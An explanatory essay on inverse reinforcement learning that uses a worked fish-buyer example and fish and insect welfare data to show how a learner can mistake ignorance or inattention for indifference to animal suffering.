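# Inferring Indifference or Ignorance from Neglect of Suffering in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

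## What does it mean to infer values from people who ignore fish and insects?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone values from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. Chess is easy to score: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg, let alone running a household. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed that a program might instead infer the reward function by watching people.

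Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside an older branch of economics that infers consumers' preferences in nearly the same way. The largest real-world application they know of is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to infer from people's routes how they traded distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16–24%.

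A program that has the reward function can work out what a person would want in a new situation, whereas one that just copies people works well only in situations like those in the data. But working that out requires getting the person's values right, and behavior also depends on what people believe and what they happen to be thinking about.

Most shoppers buy fish without regard to how the fish died, and hardly anyone thinks about the insects that went into a bag of animal feed. Neglect here means behavior that takes little or no account of some suffering, whatever the reason. The person may be indifferent, with a reward function that gives the suffering little or no weight. They may be factually ignorant, so that they would mind the suffering but think it unlikely that the animal suffers. Or they may be inattentive, so that they mind and believe the animal suffers but don't think of it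 when choosing. A program that learns from such a person and then acts for them has to assign a value to fish suffering, and a value that is right for someone who is indifferent is badly wrong for someone who is ignorant or inattentive.

### From behavior to a reward function

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each moment a person is in some state s (at the fish counter, with a certain amount of money) and takes an action a (buying something). The action brings a reward r(s,a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is a complete description of behavior, and the most that an observer could ever learn by watching. Since actions have later consequences, what guides choice is the total value

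Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q. Real shoppers buy different things on different days, so a model that allows only the best action would fail on almost any data. The common remedy is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

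π(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the person's choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one.

Economists derive this formula by supposing that people always pick their best option, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a passing craving. In the machine-learning literature, as Rawat and Rust point out, the variation in choices comes from an extra term in the objective that favors varied choices for their own sake. Other researchers attribute the variation to human error. All of these accounts predict the same behavior, so even ordinary variation in someone's shopping has several explanations that differ about what the person wants.

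To make the reward function something a program can estimate, modelers often build it from features, which are measurable properties of an outcome, each with a weight:

r = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

For a fish, the features might be price, taste and the amount of suffering at slaughter. The learner tries a set of weights, computes the policy those weights imply, compares it with the choices people made, and adjusts the weights until the two match as closely as possible. The final weight on suffering is its estimate of how much people care about it.

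That estimate is only as good as its assumptions about the planner, which is whatever turns a person's values into actions, including beliefs, attention, habits and errors. The Boltzmann rule with accurate beliefs is one planner, and the same rule with a false belief about trout is another. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behavior are called a decomposition of that behavior. A reward function is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely.

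Many reward functions can account for the same choices, so choices often do not identify a single one. Rawat and Rust treat this as a foundational problem for both economists and computer scientists. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices, because only differences between options matter. Ambiguity about the planner is worse, and an impossibility theorem shows that observing more behavior alone will not remove it.

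### Why fish and insects are a hard case

The stakes are large, if only because so many fish are caught. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, estimate an average catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019. They divided the tonnages published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by estimates of what one fish of each species weighs. The range is wide because the weights are rough, and it leaves out illegal catches and fish that boats throw back. They also estimate that over half of the 2010 catch by number went into fishmeal and oil, so most of these fish were never sold where shoppers could choose or refuse them.

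Farms also killed an estimated 124 billion fish in 2019, nine times the figure for 1990, according to *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023). Fishcount's update, *numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*, gives about 130 billion for 2022. Estimates for insects are less certain. *Chains of Commerce*, a review of the wildlife trade, cites a 2020 estimate that 370 to 430 billion crickets are sold or killed a year. The median projection in Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* is that producers will kill 3.9 trillion larvae in 2030, but it comes from a simple model of investment in an industry where several big firms have failed.

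How the fish die is better documented. Stunning means making an animal unconscious before killing it, usually with an electric current or a blow to the head. European slaughterhouses have to stun cattle and pigs. The vast majority of farmed fish worldwide are killed without stunning, commonly in ice slurry or by asphyxiation, according to Lambert, Gräns and colleagues (2026), in *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare*. Carpenter, Vanderzwalmen and Lambert (2025) report in *Economic Feasibility of Implementing Stunning for Farmed Fish in the EU* that, of the five main species on EU fish farms, salmon are routinely stunned but carp, trout, seabass and seabream are not. Some farms use water saturated with carbon dioxide, in which seabass may take up to 20 minutes to lose consciousness. Fishing crews mostly do not stun their catch either.

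Even brief exposure to air can harm fish. Lambert and colleagues describe an experiment on rainbow trout that had just swum to exhaustion. Twelve hours later, 88% of the trout that had stayed in the water were alive, compared with 62% of those that had spent 30 seconds in air and 28% of those that had spent a minute. These figures reflect bodily stress, and a skeptic could accept them while denying that trout feel anything.

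The skeptic's point rests on a distinction between nociception and pain. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli together with a reflex response, and it occurs across the animal kingdom. Pain is the unpleasant experience that may go with it, and nobody can observe that directly in another species. For fish the indirect evidence goes well beyond reflexes. Most species struggle in air, and fish later avoid places where they have met it. Mood and Brooke take the research to show that fish detect painful stimuli and also appear to feel bad, and the farmed-fish codes of the World Organisation for Animal Health presuppose as much. (Some of the authors of these fish papers work for animal-welfare groups, which is a reason to rely on the findings more than on the adjectives.)

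The evidence for insects is newer and less complete. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) cut off or burned the foot of one middle leg in black garden ants, handled a control group without injuring it, and later put all the ants on a slowly warming plate. Four days after the injury, the amputees began to speed up at 36 °C and the controls at 38 °C. Burned ants didn't speed up until 40 °C, but both injured groups began spending more time moving at lower temperatures than the controls did. Such lasting sensitivity is harder to explain as a reflex. In earlier work on fruit flies, it persisted for three weeks, and flies without heads could not complete the escape response. Vorjans and colleagues conclude only that pain is plausible in at least some orders of adult insects. They tested adult ants, but most of the insects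 in the farming projection are larvae.

Scientific opinion follows roughly the same pattern. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) groups fish and insects together as animals with "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience, a step below mammals and birds. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 animal-behavior researchers and found more of a difference between the two. In the survey, 53% ascribed emotions to most or all fish, while 67% ascribed them to at least some insects, a much weaker claim. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.9 for fish and 2.5 for insects. The sample was small and self-selected, and nearly half were graduate students, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

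In that survey, the less sure the researchers were about a group of animals, the fewer of its members they credited with emotions, and the correlation was almost perfect. Zipple and colleagues conclude that respondents assumed emotions were absent when they did not know. They could see this only because they had asked about confidence in a separate question. Someone watching an experimenter handle fish, or a shopper buy them, has no separate measure of confidence to help interpret the neglect.

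### The buyer at the fish counter

A small example with invented figures makes the ambiguity precise. A shop sells two portions of fish that are alike except that one comes from a fish stunned before slaughter and costs 2 units more. Carpenter and colleagues calculate that stunning does add some cost on most EU farms, though on some trout farms it would save money on labor. The example assumes that stunning always works, although in practice it sometimes fails.

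Three numbers describe the buyer:

- w is the weight on the suffering that stunning avoids, in the same units as the price. It is what sparing the fish would be worth to a buyer who was certain that fish feel pain and had the matter fully in mind.
- b is the buyer's credence that fish feel pain, a degree of belief from 0 to 1.
- m is attention, also from 0 (the suffering never enters the decision) to 1 (it enters at full strength).

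A buyer who is half sure that there is suffering to avoid counts on half the benefit, so w is multiplied by b. Attention shrinks it in the same way. The advantage of the stunned fish, as the buyer sees it while choosing, is

D = w·b·m − 2

With only two options the Boltzmann rule simplifies, and the probability of choosing the stunned fish is

1 / (1 + exp(−β·D))

Suppose that buyers choose it 18% of the time. Setting β = 1 and solving gives D ≈ −1.5, so w·b·m is about 0.5. The learner can infer only this product from the data, not the separate values of w, b and m.

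| Reading | w | b | m | w·b·m | D | Chance of choosing stunned fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little concern | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Factual ignorance | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Inattention | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

The first buyer knows that the fish suffers and has this in mind, but would pay only half a unit to prevent it, a quarter of the surcharge. The second would pay 5 units, well over the surcharge, if certain that fish feel pain, but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they do. The third is certain that they do and would also pay 5 units, but at the counter the thought has only a tenth of its proper force. Here w belongs to the reward function, while b, m and β belong to the planner. The three rows decompose the same behavior in different ways, and their values of w, which the learner is trying to infer, differ by up to a factor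 of ten.

The first row is labeled "little concern" rather than "indifference" because a buyer with w = 0 and β = 1 doesn't match the data. That buyer would pick the stunned fish about 12% of the time, through the randomness in the choice rule, while the data show 18%. The row therefore uses a small positive weight in place of indifference. Strict indifference (w = 0) also gives 18% if β is lowered to 0.75, which makes the buyer's choices slightly noisier.

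In the example, m means that the suffering enters every decision at a tenth of its strength. It could instead mean that the buyer thinks of the fish on one trip in ten and then gives the suffering full weight. That buyer would choose the stunned portion about 95% of the time on those trips and 12% on the others, which averages out at 20%, compared with 18% in the example. This small difference shows that behavior can contain evidence of how a planner works even when it doesn't settle the broader interpretation.

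How the learner should use the table depends on what its users want it to do. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things that people might want an AI system to follow. The list includes revealed preferences, which are what a person's behavior shows they prefer, and informed preferences, which are what the person would want if rational and informed. The three buyers have identical revealed preferences, so an assistant that follows those should usually buy the standard fish for any of them. An assistant that follows informed preferences should pay the extra 2 units for two of the buyers, but it cannot work out which two from the sales records.

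## Why can watching more behavior not show whether people care?

Longer sales records would not show whether the buyer cares, even if they let the learner predict exactly what the buyer would do at every fish counter, at every price, on every day of their life. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner with such complete knowledge of a person's behavior and surroundings can still conclude nothing about their reward function without an assumption about the planner.

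### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so p(R) is how someone with values R and planner p would behave. The planner need not be good at getting what R rewards. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Inferring someone's values means choosing one compatible pair over the others.

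The first part of their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, whichever R was chosen.

Buying the stunned fish 18% of the time is compatible with a reward function on which sparing one fish is worth a year's wages, one that rewards fish suffering, or one that concerns only stamps. This is because there is a planner that has people buy the stunned fish 18% of the time whatever they value. The other half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π will produce it from some reward function. Watching behavior therefore rules out no values, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce this behavior.

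A learner that works with probabilities runs into the same gap. To judge how well a reward function explains the behavior, it has to add up over planners:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

The program can't calculate this sum without P(p), the probability it assigns to each planner before seeing any behavior. When a program reports a single weight for fish suffering, its designers have supplied P(p), often by assigning all the probability to the Boltzmann rule with accurate beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the need to supply P(p) as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

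The resulting mistakes can be large. A policy's regret is the value it loses, measured by the person's true reward function, compared with the best policy available. For any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this for machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower and short-circuiting its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to people by treating a person's behavior as a corrupted version of the behavior that would serve them best.

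The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose, for example, that an assistant knows only that the stunned fish is either 3 units better for the buyer (someone who would pay 5 to spare a fish and has to pay 2) or 3 units worse. If it always buys the stunned fish, or never does, it may lose 3 each time. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1.5 on average in either case. No strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, because the average losses in the two cases always add up to 3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem in which the loss is a share of the attainable value. If the set of possible reward functions is rich enough, no policy can guarantee to lose less than half, and in the simplest example an agent can do no better than alternate between two states.

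This bound is a worst case that depends on treating a reward function and its opposite as equally plausible. Hardly anyone believes that shoppers are as likely to enjoy the suffering of fish as to mind it. The bound applies to a learner with no prior assumptions about such matters, so there is good reason to build some in.

### Simplicity does not favor the sensible reading

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner cannot solve the problem with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. In other settings the rule usually helps. Scientists use it to choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of data points, and it usually gets learners around "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method can do well if it assumes nothing about the problem. A reviewer of the conference version,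 *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and advised emphasizing simplicity instead.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. A learner with a simplicity prior starts out giving shorter programs a higher probability. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves that probability.

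Their argument uses three degenerate pairs, which fit the behavior perfectly but don't explain it. The paper's policies fix one action in each state, so the example here is a hundred particular trips to the shop. The buyer takes the stunned fish on 18 of them.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it means for the fish buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure habit | Gives back π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and buys by rote |
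| Perfect success | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly this neglect, and gets it on every trip |
| Perfect failure | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants the other fish on every trip, and always fails |

An assistant that concluded the buyer acts purely from habit would have no reason to buy anything in particular. If it concluded that the buyer always chooses what they want, it would keep buying as the buyer does. If it concluded that the buyer always chooses the opposite of what they want, it would reverse every purchase and buy 82 stunned fish instead of 18, which would be good for the fish but based on bad reasoning.

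All three pairs are among the simplest that fit (Proposition 7). The shortest program for any compatible pair can produce π by running its planner on its reward function, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Perfect success, for example, needs a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π prescribes, and a loop that finds the action with the highest score. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair, so no explanation of the buyer can be much simpler than "wants exactly this neglect".

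Proposition 8 applies to the sensible explanations themselves. Suppose a planner p with reward R produces π, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behavior as (p, R) but has the opposite values. Its program needs only two extra minus signs.

In the fish example, the factually ignorant buyer has w = 5 and b = 0.1. Flipping this buyer's preferences gives a buyer who would pay 5 units to make sure that the fish suffered, and who likes parting with money. The flipped buyer values the stunned fish 1.5 units more, because the pleasure of paying 2 units more outweighs the half unit lost by forgoing the expected suffering. But the flipped planner has β = −1, so it favors worse options and picks the stunned fish with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%.

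Control engineers routinely describe a machine as minimizing a cost where a reinforcement-learning researcher would describe it as maximizing a reward, and the two descriptions differ by exactly these two minus signs. We can't tell from the behavior or the length of the program whether a number inside the model represents something the person wants or something they want to avoid.

Observing more behavior doesn't help, because two pairs that predict the same behavior keep the same relative probability however much is observed, as Armstrong stresses in a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. If the flipped pair is three bits longer than the original, it starts with an eighth of the original's probability and will still have an eighth after a billion purchases.

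This ambiguity is a bigger problem for reward functions than for physics, which also has theories that no observation can tell apart. Armstrong's example is a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can use either theory, because they make the same predictions, but two reward functions that predict the same behavior can call for opposite actions from an assistant. The ambiguity matters more in physics when physicists ask what would have happened under different starting conditions, because then it matters which part of a theory they treat as law.

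Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. Pure habit still counts as simple, because its planner ignores the reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two also count as simple if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails too, since pure habit has a trivial reward function and the other two have trivial planners. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows mixtures, such as a buyer who shops by pure habit on weekdays and gets exactly what they want at weekends.

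Both propositions assume a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character and every other pair takes many pages, but then the designer has chosen the answer in advance.

The paper also claims that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against the sensible pair. Nobody has proved this claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann call Conjecture 9, but they give several reasons for it. A full account of a person has to quantify their biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may judge it differently on another day, so anyone who splits behavior into values and mistakes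 is adding judgments that are not in the behavior. And after centuries of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do.

These arguments show that a sensible account of a person is complicated, but the conjecture needs it to be more complicated than other accounts of the same behavior. Human behavior is itself complicated. If brains contain something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program that reproduces the behavior may have to include both, and then the sensible pair would be about as short as any other. An account can also answer more questions than the bare policy without being longer. The reviewer who wanted more emphasis on simplicity at first called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

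Whether the conjecture is true makes little difference for the fish buyer. If it is false, the sensible pair is among the shortest, but so are the three degenerate pairs and the sensible pair's opposite, and their lengths differ by a few bits at most. A learner that always chose the shortest program might then get the right answer, but only by a margin that depends on the programming language.

### What a change of surroundings can settle

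More observation resolves much of the older ambiguity, in which several reward functions fit one policy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside the harmless part, such as the choice of units. The rest comes from reward functions that lead to the same behavior in one environment but would lead to different behavior in another. They let the learner choose the environments, and prove that if it can freely set the consequences of actions, it needs only a few environments to remove all of this remaining ambiguity.

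Even so, no experiment can rule out one alternative, a reward function that is the same for every outcome. An agent with this reward function has no preference between outcomes, so it might do anything, including what the observer saw. Amin and Singh exclude this case by definition, requiring their learner to recover the reward function only if the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the ambiguity for a Boltzmann-rational agent. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n·k numbers. The policy reveals only n·(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, and Cao and colleagues show that these are the values V(s) of being in each state. Choose any V at all, and the reward function

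r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

will produce the policy π.

Watching more behavior in the same setting still doesn't show how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from where it leads. A shopper may buy stunned fish because they care about the fish, or to keep the good opinion of a fishmonger they will need next week. Both explanations fit the shopper's purchases at that counter, but they predict different purchases in a self-service store. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which it is also enough to watch several people who want the same things in different circumstances,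 or one person whose circumstances change over time.

Price is the easiest thing to change at the fish counter. At a surcharge of 2, the strictly indifferent buyer (w = 0 and β = 0.75) and the buyer with little concern (w = 0.5 and β = 1) look the same. If both fish cost the same, the indifferent buyer takes the stunned one half the time and the other buyer takes it 62% of the time. So watching more behavior does let us answer one question, whether the suffering affects these purchases at all.

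But all of these results fix the planner in advance. Amin and Singh's agent always acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues' agent follows the Boltzmann rule and knows how its actions turn out. Each new environment then narrows down the reward function. If the learner has to infer the planner too, a new environment may not help, because the learner can attribute whatever people do there to the planner. Theorem 1 already covers this case, because a state can include which shop the buyer is in and what everything costs. π can therefore describe behavior in a thousand environments at once, and for any reward function there is still a planner that leads from it to π.

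### What a sensible planner leaves open

These planners are unrealistic. People don't buy fish by a rule that ignores everything they want, and they don't reliably do the opposite of what they want. We can therefore exclude such planners by requiring β to be positive, so that better options are more likely to be chosen. We can also build the reward function from price, taste and suffering, rather than from "doing whatever one does", and keep credence b and attention m between 0 and 1.

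This rules out every pair that made the theorem seem absurd at the fish counter. Pure habit is ruled out because a Boltzmann-rational buyer who wanted nothing would take each fish half the time. Perfect success is ruled out because no weights on price, taste and suffering would single out 18 particular trips from a hundred otherwise identical ones. Perfect failure and the flipped buyer are ruled out because both need a planner that favors worse options. These exclusions are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, since no observation could establish them, but few people would object to them.

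Plausible planners also leave ambiguities, even about why someone's choices vary randomly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' and machine-learning accounts of this randomness reduce to the same equations, but the explanation still matters to an assistant. If the randomness comes from passing wants, the buyer really preferred the stunned fish on 18 trips in a hundred. If it comes from error, those 18 purchases were mistakes, and an assistant trying to serve the buyer better would stop making them.

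An observer who doesn't know what a person believes may not be able to tell even opposite goals apart. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds four tens. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand takes the money. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and concludes from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under both because Alice's beliefs about Bob's cards also differ.

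The fish buyer's beliefs do the same work less dramatically. Written out as an expected value, the advantage of the stunned fish at full attention is

b·(w − 2) + (1 − b)·(−2) = w·b − 2

If the weight doubles and the credence halves, every purchase stays as likely as before. Changing the surcharge replaces the 2 but doesn't change the product w·b·m. Offering a choice between slaughter methods that cause different amounts of suffering doesn't separate weight from credence either, because if one method causes x times as much, the benefit of avoiding it becomes w·b·m·x, which contains the same product. The three buyers in the original table therefore still behave alike at other prices, all taking the stunned fish 38% of the time at a surcharge of 1 and 62% of the time with no surcharge.

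Two prices are enough to determine β and the product of w, b and m. More prices and more years of records make the estimate of the product more precise but don't separate its factors. Since b and m can't be more than 1, w must be at least as large as the product, so this buyer would pay at least half a unit to spare a fish that was certain to suffer. This rules out complete indifference. The records set no upper bound on w, because a very large concern held back by doubt or distraction could produce the same choices.

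When the product is zero, the lower bound disappears as well. This may be usual for the insects in animal feed. People who never think of the insects (m = 0) buy the same things they would if they didn't care, whatever the value of their w.

Intermittent attention leaves a larger trace when prices are equal. A buyer who thinks of the fish on one trip in ten would then choose the stunned one about 55% of the time, compared with 62% for the buyers in the table. With enough sales, a learner could detect that difference. But a buyer who always remembers the fish and cares about them only one day in ten would leave the same trace, as would one whose belief in fish pain came and went.

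Comparing animals can't show how much a buyer cares about fish without an assumption about how that concern compares with their concern for pigs. Suppose the same buyer is certain that pigs feel pain, has the pigs fully in mind, and buys pork in a way that puts their w at 5 for a similar amount of suffering. If they care as much about suffering in a fish as in a pig, then w is 5 for fish too, and doubt or inattention must explain the rest of their neglect of fish. But many people care more about pigs than about fish, and the learner was trying to find out whether this buyer is one of them.

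Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so someone who leaves theirs at home may think rain unlikely or may not mind getting wet. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices between bets. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a given prize is worth the same in every state. Otherwise, one can scale up the utilities in one state and scale down its probability to match, and every choice stays the same.

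In principle, a bet would separate w from b. The buyer would pay at most 10·b for a bet that returns 10 units if fish feel pain and nothing if they don't, regardless of how much the buyer cares about fish. This works only if money is worth the same to the buyer whether or not fish feel pain, which is Savage's assumption again, and someone would have to find out whether fish feel pain to settle the bet.

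Later theorists tried other approaches. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about, and Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind added the preferences a person would have under hypothetical probabilities. Neither approach helps much with fish purchases, because shoppers can't influence whether fish feel pain, and sales records don't show what they would buy if they were certain either way. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the probabilities we infer for the same person can depend on whether we treat a sum in dollars or a sum in yen as the constant prize.

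Rawat and Rust put the general problem as a count of unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy consists of |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. Behind it stand

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns: one discount factor, the rewards (with one action's reward in each state already fixed), and the person's beliefs about which state will follow each action. With ten states and two actions, a perfect observer has 10 numbers from which to work out 211. Beliefs account for 200 of them, or 180 if one allows for the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The fish buyer is a miniature of this, with one observed number at a given price and four unknowns, w, b, m and β.

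Researchers have to assume some of the unknowns to infer the others. In work that Rawat and Rust describe, Axel Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. They could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they knew the rewards and only had to infer the beliefs. Economists more often assume that beliefs are correct and infer the rewards. When shoppers buy fish, the learner knows neither how much they mind the fish's suffering nor how likely they think that suffering is.

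## Which assumptions lead a learner to read neglect as indifference?

A learner that has to act needs a single weight for fish suffering, but sales records give it only the product of weight, credence and attention. To separate the weight from the other two, its designers usually rely on standard assumptions that make the mathematics manageable and that nobody chose with animals in mind. Most of these assumptions can make a fish buyer who would care about the suffering look indifferent to it.

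### Assuming that buyers know the facts

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this assumption strong, but it is very convenient. If commuters are right about how often a bridge jams, a modeler can count the jams and use that frequency as the commuters' belief. In the earlier example with ten states and two actions, assuming rational expectations removes 200 of the 211 unknowns.

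The assumption that people know the true probability makes sense for a bridge, because commuters find out every morning whether they were right. Fish buyers never find out whether the trout suffered, and modelers have no record of outcomes to count. In practice, the "true probability" that fish feel pain is the designers' own credence, which their learner attributes to every buyer.

Designers who are certain that fish feel pain would set b = 1. They would also implicitly set m = 1, because the standard Boltzmann rule has no term for attention. The product w × b × m is 0.5, so their learner would infer w = 0.5 for all three buyers in the original table, although two of them have w = 5. Designers who were half sure that fish feel pain would get w = 1, and designers who put the chance at one in ten would get w = 5. The learner therefore infers less concern for fish when its designers are more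 confident that fish feel pain.

If shoppers' errors are random, their beliefs only need to be right on average, since one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. But the animal-behavior researchers whom Zipple and colleagues surveyed seem to have assumed that emotions were absent when they didn't know. If shoppers do the same, they will tend to underestimate, and averaging over more of them won't correct the error.

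### Using one parameter for every kind of mistake

The Boltzmann rule represents all of a buyer's inconsistency with one number, β. If two portions of fish are identical but one costs 2 units more, buyers have no reason to choose the more expensive one, so every sale of it is noise. β determines how often such sales happen. The learner in effect compares the 18% of purchases that went to the stunned fish with the share that noise alone would produce.

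| Assumed β | Expected sales of the dearer of two identical portions | Inferred w·b·m when the stunned fish gets 18% of sales | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | −1 | Would pay to have the fish suffer |
| 0.75 | 18% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 12% | 0.5 | Slightly concerned |
| 1.5 | 5% | 1 | More concerned |

A learner that assumes β = 0.5 predicts that indifferent buyers will choose the more expensive, stunned fish 27% of the time. Buyers chose it only 18% of the time, so the learner infers that they dislike something about stunning. It could infer cruelty, indifference or concern from the same sales records, depending on the value of β, which the designers may have taken from a study of something else.

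This mistake is easy to fix. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that under the Boltzmann rule, a learner with the wrong β can still rank the options correctly. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a wrong β alone makes every reward wrong by the same factor. The figures in the table differ in sign only because the learner holds the surcharge at 2 and adjusts only the value of avoiding suffering. Sales at a second price would let it estimate β as well.

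A harder problem is that the same β applies to every feature the buyer responds to. A buyer may compare prices carefully but hardly glance at the welfare label. The learner estimates β from how sharply this buyer reacts to price, so it can explain the weak reaction to suffering only by a low weight w on suffering. Giving each feature its own level of attention would avoid this, but the learner would then need evidence that distinguishes low attention from low weight.

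### Starting every weight at zero

More careful designers might let b and m vary and have the learner estimate all three numbers. The data determine only their product, so the estimates depend on the prior, the probability the learner assigns to each value before it receives any sales data.

A common prior for w is a Gaussian, a bell curve, centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 1, and no preference among values of b and m, this prior makes w = 0.5 about 240,000 times as plausible as w = 5. With a standard deviation of 5, the ratio is only 1.6. Both values of w can predict the same sales, so no amount of data changes either ratio. If the learner concludes that people hardly care, that conclusion comes from the standard deviation chosen for the prior.

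Another choice is a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favors sparse reward functions, in which most weights are zero or close to it. With a scale of 1, it favors w = 0.5 over w = 5 by a factor of 90. Designers can adopt this prior without realizing it, because Ng and Russell's original method picks the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and Rawat and Rust report a proof that this amounts to using a Laplacian prior.

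Starting each feature's weight at zero is reasonable because most features of a fish, such as its barcode or the color of its crate, matter to nobody. A learner with thousands of features and limited data would otherwise fit weights to coincidences. Designers could give suffering a wider prior than barcodes, on the grounds that people are more likely to care about it. That is probably true, but it is a normative assumption that the sales records can't support.

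Economists have another way to choose among reward functions that fit the data equally well. They fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often at zero, and measure other rewards against it. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits behavior perfectly. Suppose the anchor is buying the standard fish, with its reward fixed at zero, and the supplier kills the fish with ice slurry one week and carbon dioxide the next. The model then assigns the purchase the same reward in both weeks, however much the suffering differs.

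### Leaving suffering out of the description

A learner can only assign weights to features in its description of the world. If its only features are price and taste, it has to attribute the 18% to them. At β = 1, it would infer that stunned fish tastes half a unit better.

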